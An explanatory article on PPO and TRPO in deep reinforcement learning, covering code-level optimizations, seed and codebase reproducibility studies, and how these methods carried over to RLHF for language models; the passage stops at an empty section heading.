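# Code-level optimizations in deep reinforcement learning for control, and what carried over to RLHF

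## Policy gradients, TRPO, PPO and their use on language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) became popular algorithms for training simulated robots and video-game players. Researchers began applying PPO to language models in 2019, and it became the standard optimizer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned text predictors into assistants. PPO implementations contain many steps, called code-level optimizations, that the original paper barely mentions or omits. These steps mattered a great deal for robots, and language-model researchers kept many of them when they reused the code.

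### States, actions and advantages

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses a task called Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to learn to hop forward. The state is a list of 12 numbers that give the robot's positions and velocities, and the action is a set of torques on its joints. The reward at each time step is the robot's forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for effort, plus 1 for not having fallen over. A fall ends the episode.

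The policy is the network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. For Hopper, it can be very small. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used two hidden layers of 64 units. The network outputs the mean of a bell curve, from which the program draws the torques at random. This randomness lets the robot discover better actions than those it currently favors. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ (gamma) for each step.

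Suppose that from a certain mid-air posture the current policy goes on to earn 200 points on average, and that one particular push of the leg raises the average to 212. The first number is the value of the state, V(s). The second is the value of taking that action there, Q(s, a). Their difference, +12, is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Nobody knows these averages exactly, so a second network, the critic or value function, learns to predict V(s) from experience.

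A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's weights θ so as to increase

$$L^{PG}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

where π is the policy, the hat on A marks an estimate, and the average runs over a batch of recorded steps. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Raw returns in place of advantages would also give the right direction on average. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the algebra: action probabilities always sum to 1, so subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient alone. What changes is the noise. Hopper collects its +1 at nearly every step, so with raw returns almost every push would look like a good one.

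### Generalized advantage estimation

The advantage still has to come from somewhere. The usual recipe is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the critic's error over one step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive when a step went better than the critic had predicted. GAE then adds up the errors from time t onward, with weights that fade:

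$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

When λ (lambda) is 0, the estimate uses only the first error, so it has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. When λ is 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the return the robot actually collected minus V(s). The critic's mistakes then do no systematic harm, but the estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of everything that happened afterward. Raising λ between these extremes reduces the effect of the critic's mistakes but adds noise.

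Setting γ below 1 distorts the goal even with a perfect critic, because rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away get almost no weight, whereas setting λ below 1 causes distortion only to the extent that the critic is wrong. The best λ in the GAE experiments was therefore well below the best γ. PPO's robot experiments used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps.

### TRPO's constraint and PPO's clipping

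A policy gradient is only good advice close to the policy that collected the data. Once the robot moves differently, the recorded advantages describe behavior it no longer has. Yet collecting fresh data after every small step is wasteful, so both TRPO and PPO try to get more out of each batch without straying too far from the old policy. Both rest on the probability ratio between the new policy and the old one,

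$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which equals 1 before any update. TRPO solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)\right] \le d$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The limit d on this divergence defines the trust region, and the TRPO robot experiments set d to 0.01.

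The theory behind TRPO calls for a penalty on KL divergence rather than a limit. Schulman and colleagues proved that true performance is at least the quantity being maximized minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)² and ε is the largest absolute value of the advantage. Maximizing this lower bound exactly can never make the policy worse. But at γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, and such a heavy penalty allows only tiny steps. They therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit, and the maximum KL with the average. The guarantee does not cover this practical version, so the support for it is experimental. Over five runs per task, TRPO learned to hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty never found a gait that moved forward.

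TRPO's drawback is the machinery. To find a step that respects the limit it needs second-order information, meaning the curvature of the KL divergence as well as the slope of the objective. It approximates the step with the conjugate gradient algorithm and then searches along that direction for a safe length. The TRPO paper puts the cost at only slightly more than that of an ordinary gradient, so expense was not the whole case against it. The PPO paper's complaint is that TRPO is complicated and does not work with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or with a policy and critic that share weights. PPO was the attempt to get TRPO's reliability from ordinary first-order gradient steps. Its objective is

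$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

with ε, now the clipping range, typically 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.10 under the old policy and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. Past that point the objective is flat and the gradient from this action is zero. For an action with a negative advantage the reward for pushing it down stops at 0.08. The minimum takes care of the remaining case: if a good action has become less likely by accident, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pulls it back.

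PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push probability ratios beyond the clipping interval, but it does not prevent them from leaving it. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the first step on a new batch, so clipping has no effect on that step, and a high learning rate can move the ratios well outside the interval. How far the policy moves therefore also depends on the optimizer.

Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the objective on seven robot tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best adaptive KL penalty 0.74, and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Some limit on how far each update moves the policy was clearly needed. The evidence that clipping works better than a penalty is weaker, since clipping at 0.3 scored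 only 0.70.

### The PPO loop

Training alternates between collecting data and learning from it.

1. Freeze a copy of the policy and run it for a fixed number of steps, often in several simulators at once, while recording states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
2. Compute an advantage for every step with GAE. Where the recording stops in mid-episode, the critic's prediction stands in for the rest.
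3. Shuffle the data into minibatches and go through all of it several times (each pass is an epoch). Every minibatch gives one gradient step on the clipped objective for the policy, and one on the squared prediction error for the critic.
4. Throw the data away and start again with the new policy.

For the robots, each batch of 2,048 steps was used for 10 epochs in minibatches of 64. With a single simulator, this gives 320 gradient steps per batch. On Atari games, eight simulators ran for 128 steps each, and three epochs in minibatches of 256 gave 12 gradient steps per batch.

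### What counts as a code-level optimization

Implementing exactly the loop above gives a working PPO, but not the version behind most published results. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the PPO paper with the code in OpenAI's public Baselines repository. The code also divided rewards by a running standard deviation, initialized the weights with a special scheme, and trained the critic on a clipped loss instead of plain squared error. The study defined code-level optimizations as changes to the algorithm that appear only in implementations or that papers describe as auxiliary details, and it attributed most of PPO's gain over TRPO to them.

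The second half of the definition covers published details that are easy to miss. For example, the PPO paper's hyperparameter table for Atari shows both the learning rate and the clipping range multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 over training. The description of the algorithm doesn't mention this factor, and the table for the main robot benchmark lists a constant learning rate.

Engstrom and colleagues distinguish code-level optimizations, which intentionally change how the training algorithm operates, from neutral implementation choices, such as whether to use PyTorch or TensorFlow as the neural network library. A faithful port from one library to the other should compute the same updates up to rounding, whereas dividing the rewards by a running statistic changes the numbers the optimizer works with. A comparison between two algorithms is fair only if both use the same code-level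 optimizations or neither uses any.

### From robots to language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this code directly to train a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO2, the Baselines implementation of PPO, and kept the default values for every setting they did not list. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used PPO to train models to summarize online posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) followed the method of both papers to make InstructGPT, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Human raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

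InstructGPT's recipe has three stages. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Last, PPO trains the language model to write answers that score well with the reward model. The vocabulary of control carries over like this:

| Term | Hopper | RLHF |
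|---|---|---|
| State | 12 positions and velocities | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | Joint torques | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Policy | A small network with random initial weights | The language model |
| Next state | Whatever the physics simulator computes | The same text with one more token |
| Reward | At every step | One reward-model score at the end, plus a KL penalty on each token |
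| Discount γ | 0.99 | Usually 1 |

The discount γ can be 1 because every answer ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite, and there is no reason to value a good answer less for being long. Shen and colleagues note that several codebases still keep γ slightly below 1 inside GAE to reduce noise.

The KL penalty has no counterpart in the Hopper task. For each token the model pays

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

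where the reference model, π with the subscript ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The final token's reward is this penalty plus the reward model's score. It is easy to confuse the penalty with the trust region, since both limit a KL divergence. The trust region compares the policy with the one that collected the latest batch, and a policy that takes small steps can still end up far from home after thousands of batches. The penalty ties it to its starting point for the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the text varied and coherent, and partly because a reward model is only trustworthy on text like the text it learned from.

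Early RLHF implementations either fixed the KL penalty coefficient β or used a controller that changed it by at most 2 percent per update to bring the KL divergence toward a target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most of the recent implementations had dropped the controller in favor of a fixed β. Its own runs used β = 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models.

PPO in this form uses four large networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO is often used with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the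 reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a math problem. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLVR as the newest kind of post-training, the work done on a language model after its initial training on text.

### Differences that decide whether a finding transfers

A result about Hopper may or may not hold for a language model, and four differences between the settings do most to decide it.

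Unlike a Hopper policy, which starts from random weights, a language model can already write fluent answers when RLHF begins. Advice on how to initialize the policy's last layer is therefore mostly irrelevant, and the danger is instead that training will ruin what the model can already do. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a separate network for the critic because, with shared weights, the critic's updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

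The timing of the reward also differs. Hopper receives a reward at every step that depends on its speed, while the language model receives one score for the whole answer. The per-token penalties arrive earlier but contain no information about quality. With γ = 1 and the λ = 0.95 of the robot experiments, the critic's error at the last token enters the advantage of a token 100 places earlier with a weight of about 0.6 percent. Early tokens get nearly all their credit through the critic's predictions at the tokens in between, so settings for λ and the critic that suited robots could easily be wrong for language models.

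Language models also differ from robot control tasks in their actions and inputs. In Hopper, the policy samples continuous torques from a Gaussian, while GPT-2 picks one of 50,257 tokens, most of them very improbable at any given point. Atari games also have discrete actions, but only a handful. Robot control code commonly rescales the raw sensor readings, a step with no direct equivalent for a model that reads tokens.

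RLHF tends to make fewer updates on each batch. Ziegler and colleagues went through each batch four times without splitting it into minibatches, which gives four gradient steps, compared with 12 for Atari and 320 for Hopper. With fewer steps, the policy can drift less from the one that generated the answers, so clipping has less effect. With only one step per batch, every probability ratio is still 1 at the gradient computation, so PPO's clipped objective gives the same update as the plain policy gradient.

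## Early evidence that results depended on seeds and codebases

Two training runs of the same agent on Hopper usually end with different scores. The program draws the network's initial weights, the robot's starting position and every exploratory action from a random number generator, so changing the random seed, the integer that starts the generator, changes the run. In 2017 and 2018 several groups measured how much this noise affected published results. They also looked at two other reasons a score can be hard to reproduce: the effort researchers had put into tuning the settings, and steps in the code that the paper left out. Averaging over more runs reduces seed noise, but it doesn't correct for an untuned baseline or an unreported step.

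### TRPO and DDPG in several codebases

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared three public implementations of TRPO: the original code, the version in the research library rllab, and the version in OpenAI's Baselines. Each trained a policy with two hidden layers of 64 units for two million simulator steps. The tasks were HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot has to run, and Hopper. The researchers did the same for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns Q(s, a) from stored experience and adjusts the policy to increase it. The table gives average final returns over five seeds, with standard errors.

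| Algorithm and code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO, Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| DDPG, Baselines | 1,632 ± 459 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG, rllab++ (a fork of rllab) | 593 ± 155 | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1,573 ± 385 |

The original TRPO code scored more than nine times as much as the Baselines version on HalfCheetah, but slightly less on Hopper. A new algorithm that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would look clearly better than TRPO to a researcher using Baselines, but worse to one using the original code.

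The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The rllab version of TRPO had only a linear critic, while the others used neural networks, and the codebases trained their critics with different optimizers. For the learning curves in their supplement, Henderson and colleagues also used batches of 20,000 steps for rllab and the original code, but 5,000 for Baselines. They did not switch the differences on and off one at a time, so their results show that the codebases performed differently but not which lines were responsible. Engstrom and colleagues later tested individual differences in this way for PPO and TRPO.

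### Network size, activation and reward scale

Some of the largest effects came from settings that papers report but seldom tune for the baseline. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's 64-64 policy network with one of 400 and 300 units, its score fell from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah. The average KL divergence of an update was about 34 times higher with the larger network, despite clipping, and the learning rate that suited the small network was evidently too high for the large one. TRPO's Hopper score in the same codebase barely changed (2,828 and 2,909) because TRPO limits KL divergence explicitly. DDPG's HalfCheetah score rose from 4,198 to 5,579 with the larger network. Giving every algorithm the same network therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

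Each unit in PPO's policy and critic networks applies an activation function to its summed input. Changing this function from tanh to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, raised the HalfCheetah score from 2,201 to 2,971 when made in the policy network, but lowered it to 1,288 when made in the critic.

A smaller study from earlier that year had found that published baselines were poorly tuned. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, varied the settings of TRPO and DDPG one at a time. The 400-300 network did best on HalfCheetah for both algorithms, yet papers that used these algorithms as baselines had run smaller networks. The best average returns those papers reported for TRPO on HalfCheetah ranged from 2,889 to 4,855, though their training runs differed in length and settings.

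Published results also conflicted on reward scale. Users of DDPG commonly multiplied every reward by 0.1, which is cruder than the running division in PPO code. Two earlier papers had reported 0.1 as the best value, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah with no scaling. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah with multipliers below 0.01, and that the effect of a given multiplier changed when they added layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. A multiplier that worked well in one paper can therefore fail with a slightly different network.

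### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

Islam and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with the best settings they had found, changing only the seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. On HalfCheetah the two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) in a two-sample t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. On Hopper they did not (p = 0.18). Henderson and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, presented the HalfCheetah result again with the same test statistic, and it became the field's best-known warning about seeds.

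The p-value is somewhat suspect. Both groups used the same configuration, so any difference between them was due to chance, and a sound test would produce a p-value this small in fewer than two of every thousand random splits. The split may have been very unlucky, but it seems more likely that the test understated the noise. It covered the whole course of training, and measurements from one run are not independent of each other, since a robot that finds a good gait early stays ahead. The practical warning still holds, because comparisons usually set five runs against five, and at that size the curves from a single configuration diverged.

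Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven well-known papers had used. Most used three to five, and the PPO paper used three to nine, depending on the experiment. Wu and colleagues (2017) averaged only their best two or three runs, and Mnih and colleagues (2016) their best five. Picking the best runs is worse than using few runs because it raises the average, especially for the algorithm whose results vary most. Islam and colleagues found a script in rllab that searched for the best random seed.

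Henderson and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO using bootstrap confidence intervals and found that which one scored higher depended on the task. On Hopper, TRPO scored 2,965 (95 percent interval 2,854 to 3,076) and PPO scored 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847). On Swimmer, a snake-like robot in water, TRPO scored twice as high as PPO, at 214 against 107. PPO led on HalfCheetah, but with five runs each the difference fell short of conventional significance (p = 0.067). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied statistical power analysis, which estimates how many runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size.

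### Action-dependent baselines

Unreported code can do something more misleading than add error: it can produce a real improvement for which the paper then credits the wrong idea. Several papers of 2017 and 2018 tried to remove more noise from the policy gradient than a state-only baseline such as V(s) can, by subtracting a learned function φ(s, a) that also depends on the action. Such a term changes the average gradient, so the methods add a correction:

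$$\hat{g} = \left(\hat{A} - \phi(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

On average, the second term restores exactly what subtracting φ removed, so the subtraction adds no bias. The claimed benefits were lower variance and faster learning. Liu and colleagues (2018) reported that variance fell by six orders of magnitude in some cases.

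In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) first asked how much variance an action-dependent baseline could remove. They split the gradient's variance into three parts, due to the states the agent visits, the action it draws in each state, and everything that happens afterward. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the action. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the part due to later events dominated when they used ordinary discounted returns, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. With GAE, a perfect one would have made a difference, but a learned one left about as much variance as a learned baseline that used only the state.

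If the variance had not fallen, the published gains needed another explanation, and Tucker and colleagues looked for it in the released code. The implementation of Q-Prop, one of these methods, whitened the first term of the formula, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation σ, but left the correction term as it was. The two φ terms then no longer cancel. Treating σ as fixed, the average gradient becomes

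$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

The second part is bias, because whenever σ exceeds 1, the policy partly optimizes the learned function φ itself, including its errors. Tucker and colleagues ran the released code, a version that also divided the correction term by σ, and plain TRPO, with ten seeds each. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the released code beat TRPO and the corrected, unbiased version roughly matched it, so the improvement came from the half-applied whitening.

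Liu and colleagues' code had different problems. Its value function fitted the data poorly, leaving a large error that almost any baseline could remove. A simple state-only baseline reduced the variance about as much as their method did. The code also fitted φ to the current batch before using it on that same batch, which was another source of bias. This biased version scored best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah. Tucker and colleagues also found two critical faults in the continuous-control code for LAX, a third method, and its advantage disappeared after they fixed them. They could not check a fourth paper because its code had not yet been released.

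GAE deliberately accepts some bias, and a researcher could reasonably study Q-Prop's whitening as a method in its own right. But these papers explained their gains incorrectly, so the advice a reader would have taken from them was wrong too. The variance measurements suggested that a better critic would help more than a cleverer baseline. Tucker and colleagues gave TRPO a value function that accounts for the time left in the episode, and it outperformed the action-dependent baseline on their tasks. They limited their negative result to continuous control and thought that action-dependent baselines might still help where a single action decides the outcome, such as a step off a cliff. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites their study and that of Engstrom and colleagues as cases where implementation details produced gains that papers had credited to an algorithm.

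### Linear policies and random search

Other critics asked whether the benchmark tasks needed deep reinforcement learning at all. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) replaced the neural-network policy with a linear one, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus noise. They also tried a slightly richer policy built on random sinusoidal features of the readings. Without exploratory noise, the linear policy scored 3,651 on Hopper and the richer one scored 3,810, compared with 3,668 for a published neural network trained with TRPO. On Humanoid, the scores were 6,440, 6,849 and 6,482, in the same order. The richer policy beat the published network on five of six tasks.

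These policies were still trained with GAE advantages and a policy gradient closely related to TRPO, so the result is evidence against the need for deep networks on these tasks but provides little evidence about the training algorithm. It also showed how narrow the tasks were. Every episode started from nearly the same posture, and a small push could make a trained walker fall, after which it could not get up. When Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the starting positions, including some with the walker lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to stand up but walked less efficiently than richer policies. They concluded that the existing benchmarks could not show which architecture was best for control.

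In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) also dropped the policy gradient. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), shifts all the weights of a linear policy in a random direction, runs an episode, does the same in the opposite direction, and moves the weights toward whichever direction earned more reward, in proportion to the difference. After a million simulator steps, ARS averaged 3,047 on Hopper, against roughly 2,300 for PPO and 2,000 for TRPO. On HalfCheetah it scored 2,345, against roughly 1,900 for PPO and 0 for TRPO. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, it scored far below PPO, with 894 against about 3,500.

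The comparison favored ARS in one respect. Mania and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task, on the same three seeds they used to report its scores, but took the PPO and TRPO figures from published graphs. When they reran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds, ARS trained successful policies about 70 percent of the time on most tasks, but only 20 percent of the time on Walker2d. Few researchers working on neural-network methods would have had the compute for such a test.

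ARS also owed much of its success to code-level steps. It divides each update by the standard deviation of the collected rewards. Without this, its updates on Humanoid would have been a thousand times larger by iteration 300 than at the start. It normalizes the sensor readings by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. On Hopper, ARS needed 3,013 episodes to reach a set score with this normalization and 89,493 without it. TRPO needed about 10,000, so this one preprocessing step determined whether random search looked far better or far worse than TRPO. Finally, ARS removed the bonus for staying upright from the training reward, because the robots learned to stand still when they received it.

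The results of Mania and colleagues are strong evidence that a high score on these tasks did not require PPO, TRPO or any other elaborate algorithm, but they are weak evidence about larger problems. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) attributes part of the success of random search to the small number of weights. In one example, random search has to search only 17 dimensions, while random exploration of the actions has to search 6,000. This explanation gives no reason to expect similar success for policies with hundreds of millions of weights.

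### Statistics with a handful of runs

The advice to use more seeds was hard to follow because five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, therefore looked for statistics that work as well as possible with only three to ten runs. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play per game, then repeatedly sampled small sets of these runs to see what a normal paper would have reported.

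Papers on this benchmark usually averaged each game's scores over its runs and reported the median across games. That median was very noisy and needed 50 to 100 runs to become dependable. One game with an enormous score can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 65 of 130 scores, which excludes extreme results while still using half of the data.

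They used a stratified bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the interquartile mean. For each game, a program draws as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the interquartile mean of the resampled runs across all games and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results give the confidence interval. This worked well with about ten or more runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but warns that it needs more data than a Student's t interval, which is the better choice when the scores meet the t interval's assumptions.

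Several published rankings did not hold up. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat the older DER, but CURL's reported score was the highest reached during training, not the usual score at the end. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL, and Agarwal and colleagues found strong support for DER as the better algorithm. DER also probably beat OTR, contrary to the published medians. In the other cases, a claimed improvement became uncertain. M-IQN had been published as an improvement on Rainbow, but their intervals on the full Atari benchmark overlapped strikingly. So did the intervals for C51 and the much older DQN, once DQN used the Adam optimizer. UCB-DrAC had been published as an improvement on PLR, but its chance of doing better on a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a suite of 16 games, was only 40 to 50 percent.

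Better confidence intervals address only seed noise. The CURL comparison used different evaluation rules, and the DQN comparison depended partly on the choice of optimizer, so running more seeds would have made both estimates more precise without making the comparisons fair.

### Seeds in language-model papers

Language-model researchers face the same noise in both training and testing, because a model that samples its answers gets a different score each time it is tested. The noise in testing is better documented. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each without retraining them. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, with the worst instability on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems on which one answer is worth 3.3 points. The upper figure is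 probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation cannot exceed about 9 points with 30 independently sampled answers. Many claimed improvements are smaller than even that.

Among the RL-trained models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the number of test passes behind published AIME'24 scores ranged from 1 for the Oat-Zero models to 64 for II-Thought. They recommend at least 10. In their own standardized tests, the reported gains from RL on top of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell entirely within the variation in that starting model's scores. RL did better when it started from base models such as Qwen2.5-Math. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also moved scores by up to 15 percent, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8 percent.

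None of this measures how much results vary when the model is retrained, and there is little evidence on that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that trained one Qwen configuration to reason in Greek. The runs differed only in their seed, and their results spanned 7.7 percentage points. The language and length of the models' reasoning hardly varied between runs, so seed noise in one measure does not imply seed noise in all of them.

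*SD-Search* (2026), a paper on training models to use a search engine, reports its results more fully. It compares its RL method with a competing one, each retrained with five seeds on a 3-billion-parameter model. The new method averaged 42.8 percent exactly correct answers and the competing one 40.4 percent, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the new method scored higher on every seed. The paper still calls five seeds a modest sample and advises caution about results on any single benchmark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote." It is unknown how many language-model papers rely on single-seed results. Hochlehnert and colleagues counted test passes, and neither of the 2026 studies surveyed how often other researchers repeat their training runs.

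## PPO against TRPO with the code-level choices held equal

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues reported that PPO outperformed other online policy-gradient methods, and researchers came to credit the clipped objective for PPO's lead over TRPO. But OpenAI's PPO code also included several steps that the TRPO baselines lacked, so the two programs differed in more than their objectives. To separate these effects, Engstrom and colleagues added the extra steps to TRPO, removed them from PPO, and trained at least 80 agents for each score on the MuJoCo tasks Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid.

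### Nine code-level optimizations in Baselines

The Baselines version of PPO contained nine code-level optimizations:

1. value function clipping, which discourages large changes in the critic's predictions;
2. reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running standard deviation of discounted returns;
3. orthogonal initialization of the weights, with a scale that differs from layer to layer;
4. annealing, on some tasks, of the learning rate of the Adam optimizer;
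5. reward clipping, usually to the range from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10;
6. observation normalization, which gives the sensor readings a mean of 0 and a variance of 1;
7. observation clipping, usually to the range from −10 to 10;
8. tanh activations in the policy and the critic;
9. global gradient clipping, which shrinks the combined gradient of both networks when its length exceeds 0.5.

A researcher can add most of these steps to any policy-gradient method, so they don't belong to PPO in particular.

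Testing every on-off combination of nine steps would take 2⁹ = 512 configurations. Engstrom and colleagues didn't have the compute for that, so they fully ablated only the first four steps, which takes 2⁴ = 16 configurations. For each configuration, they trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with five seeds at every learning rate on a grid, then kept the learning rate with the best average reward, which left 80 agents per task. For each of the four steps, they compared the final rewards of the 40 agents trained with it and the 40 trained without it.

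Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a significant effect, and PPO reached its highest rewards on the grid only with them. The paper does not claim the same for value function clipping. Choosing the learning rate separately for each configuration was important, because with a single learning rate, an optimization that changes the size of the updates can look useful only because it suits that rate. The evidence consists of histograms, and the other five optimizations were not tested in a comparable way.

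### Five algorithms on three tasks

The main experiment compared PPO's clipped objective with TRPO's KL limit as ways of turning a batch of advantages into a policy update. PPO-M (for "minimal") is PPO with only the clipped objective, so it trains the critic on plain squared error, leaves the rewards unscaled, and uses the default initialization. TRPO+ is TRPO with PPO's code-level optimizations. PPO-NoClip keeps those optimizations but doesn't clip the probability ratios. All five algorithms used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and collected 2,048 steps per batch, which removed some of the differences that had complicated Henderson and colleagues' comparison of codebases.

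The table gives average rewards, with 95 percent bootstrap confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Algorithm | Code-level optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | As in Baselines | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M | None | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO | None | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
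| TRPO+ | Chosen by search | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
| PPO-NoClip | Chosen by search | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |

OpenAI reported scores of 3,424 on Walker2d and 2,316 on Hopper for the Baselines code, so the PPO in this experiment performed about as well as the original. The Humanoid scores are all low. Rajeswaran and colleagues had scored more than 6,000 on a version of this task with a linear policy. The training budgets may have differed, but the Humanoid scores here probably come from agents at an early stage of learning.

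### Dividing PPO's lead between the step rule and the code

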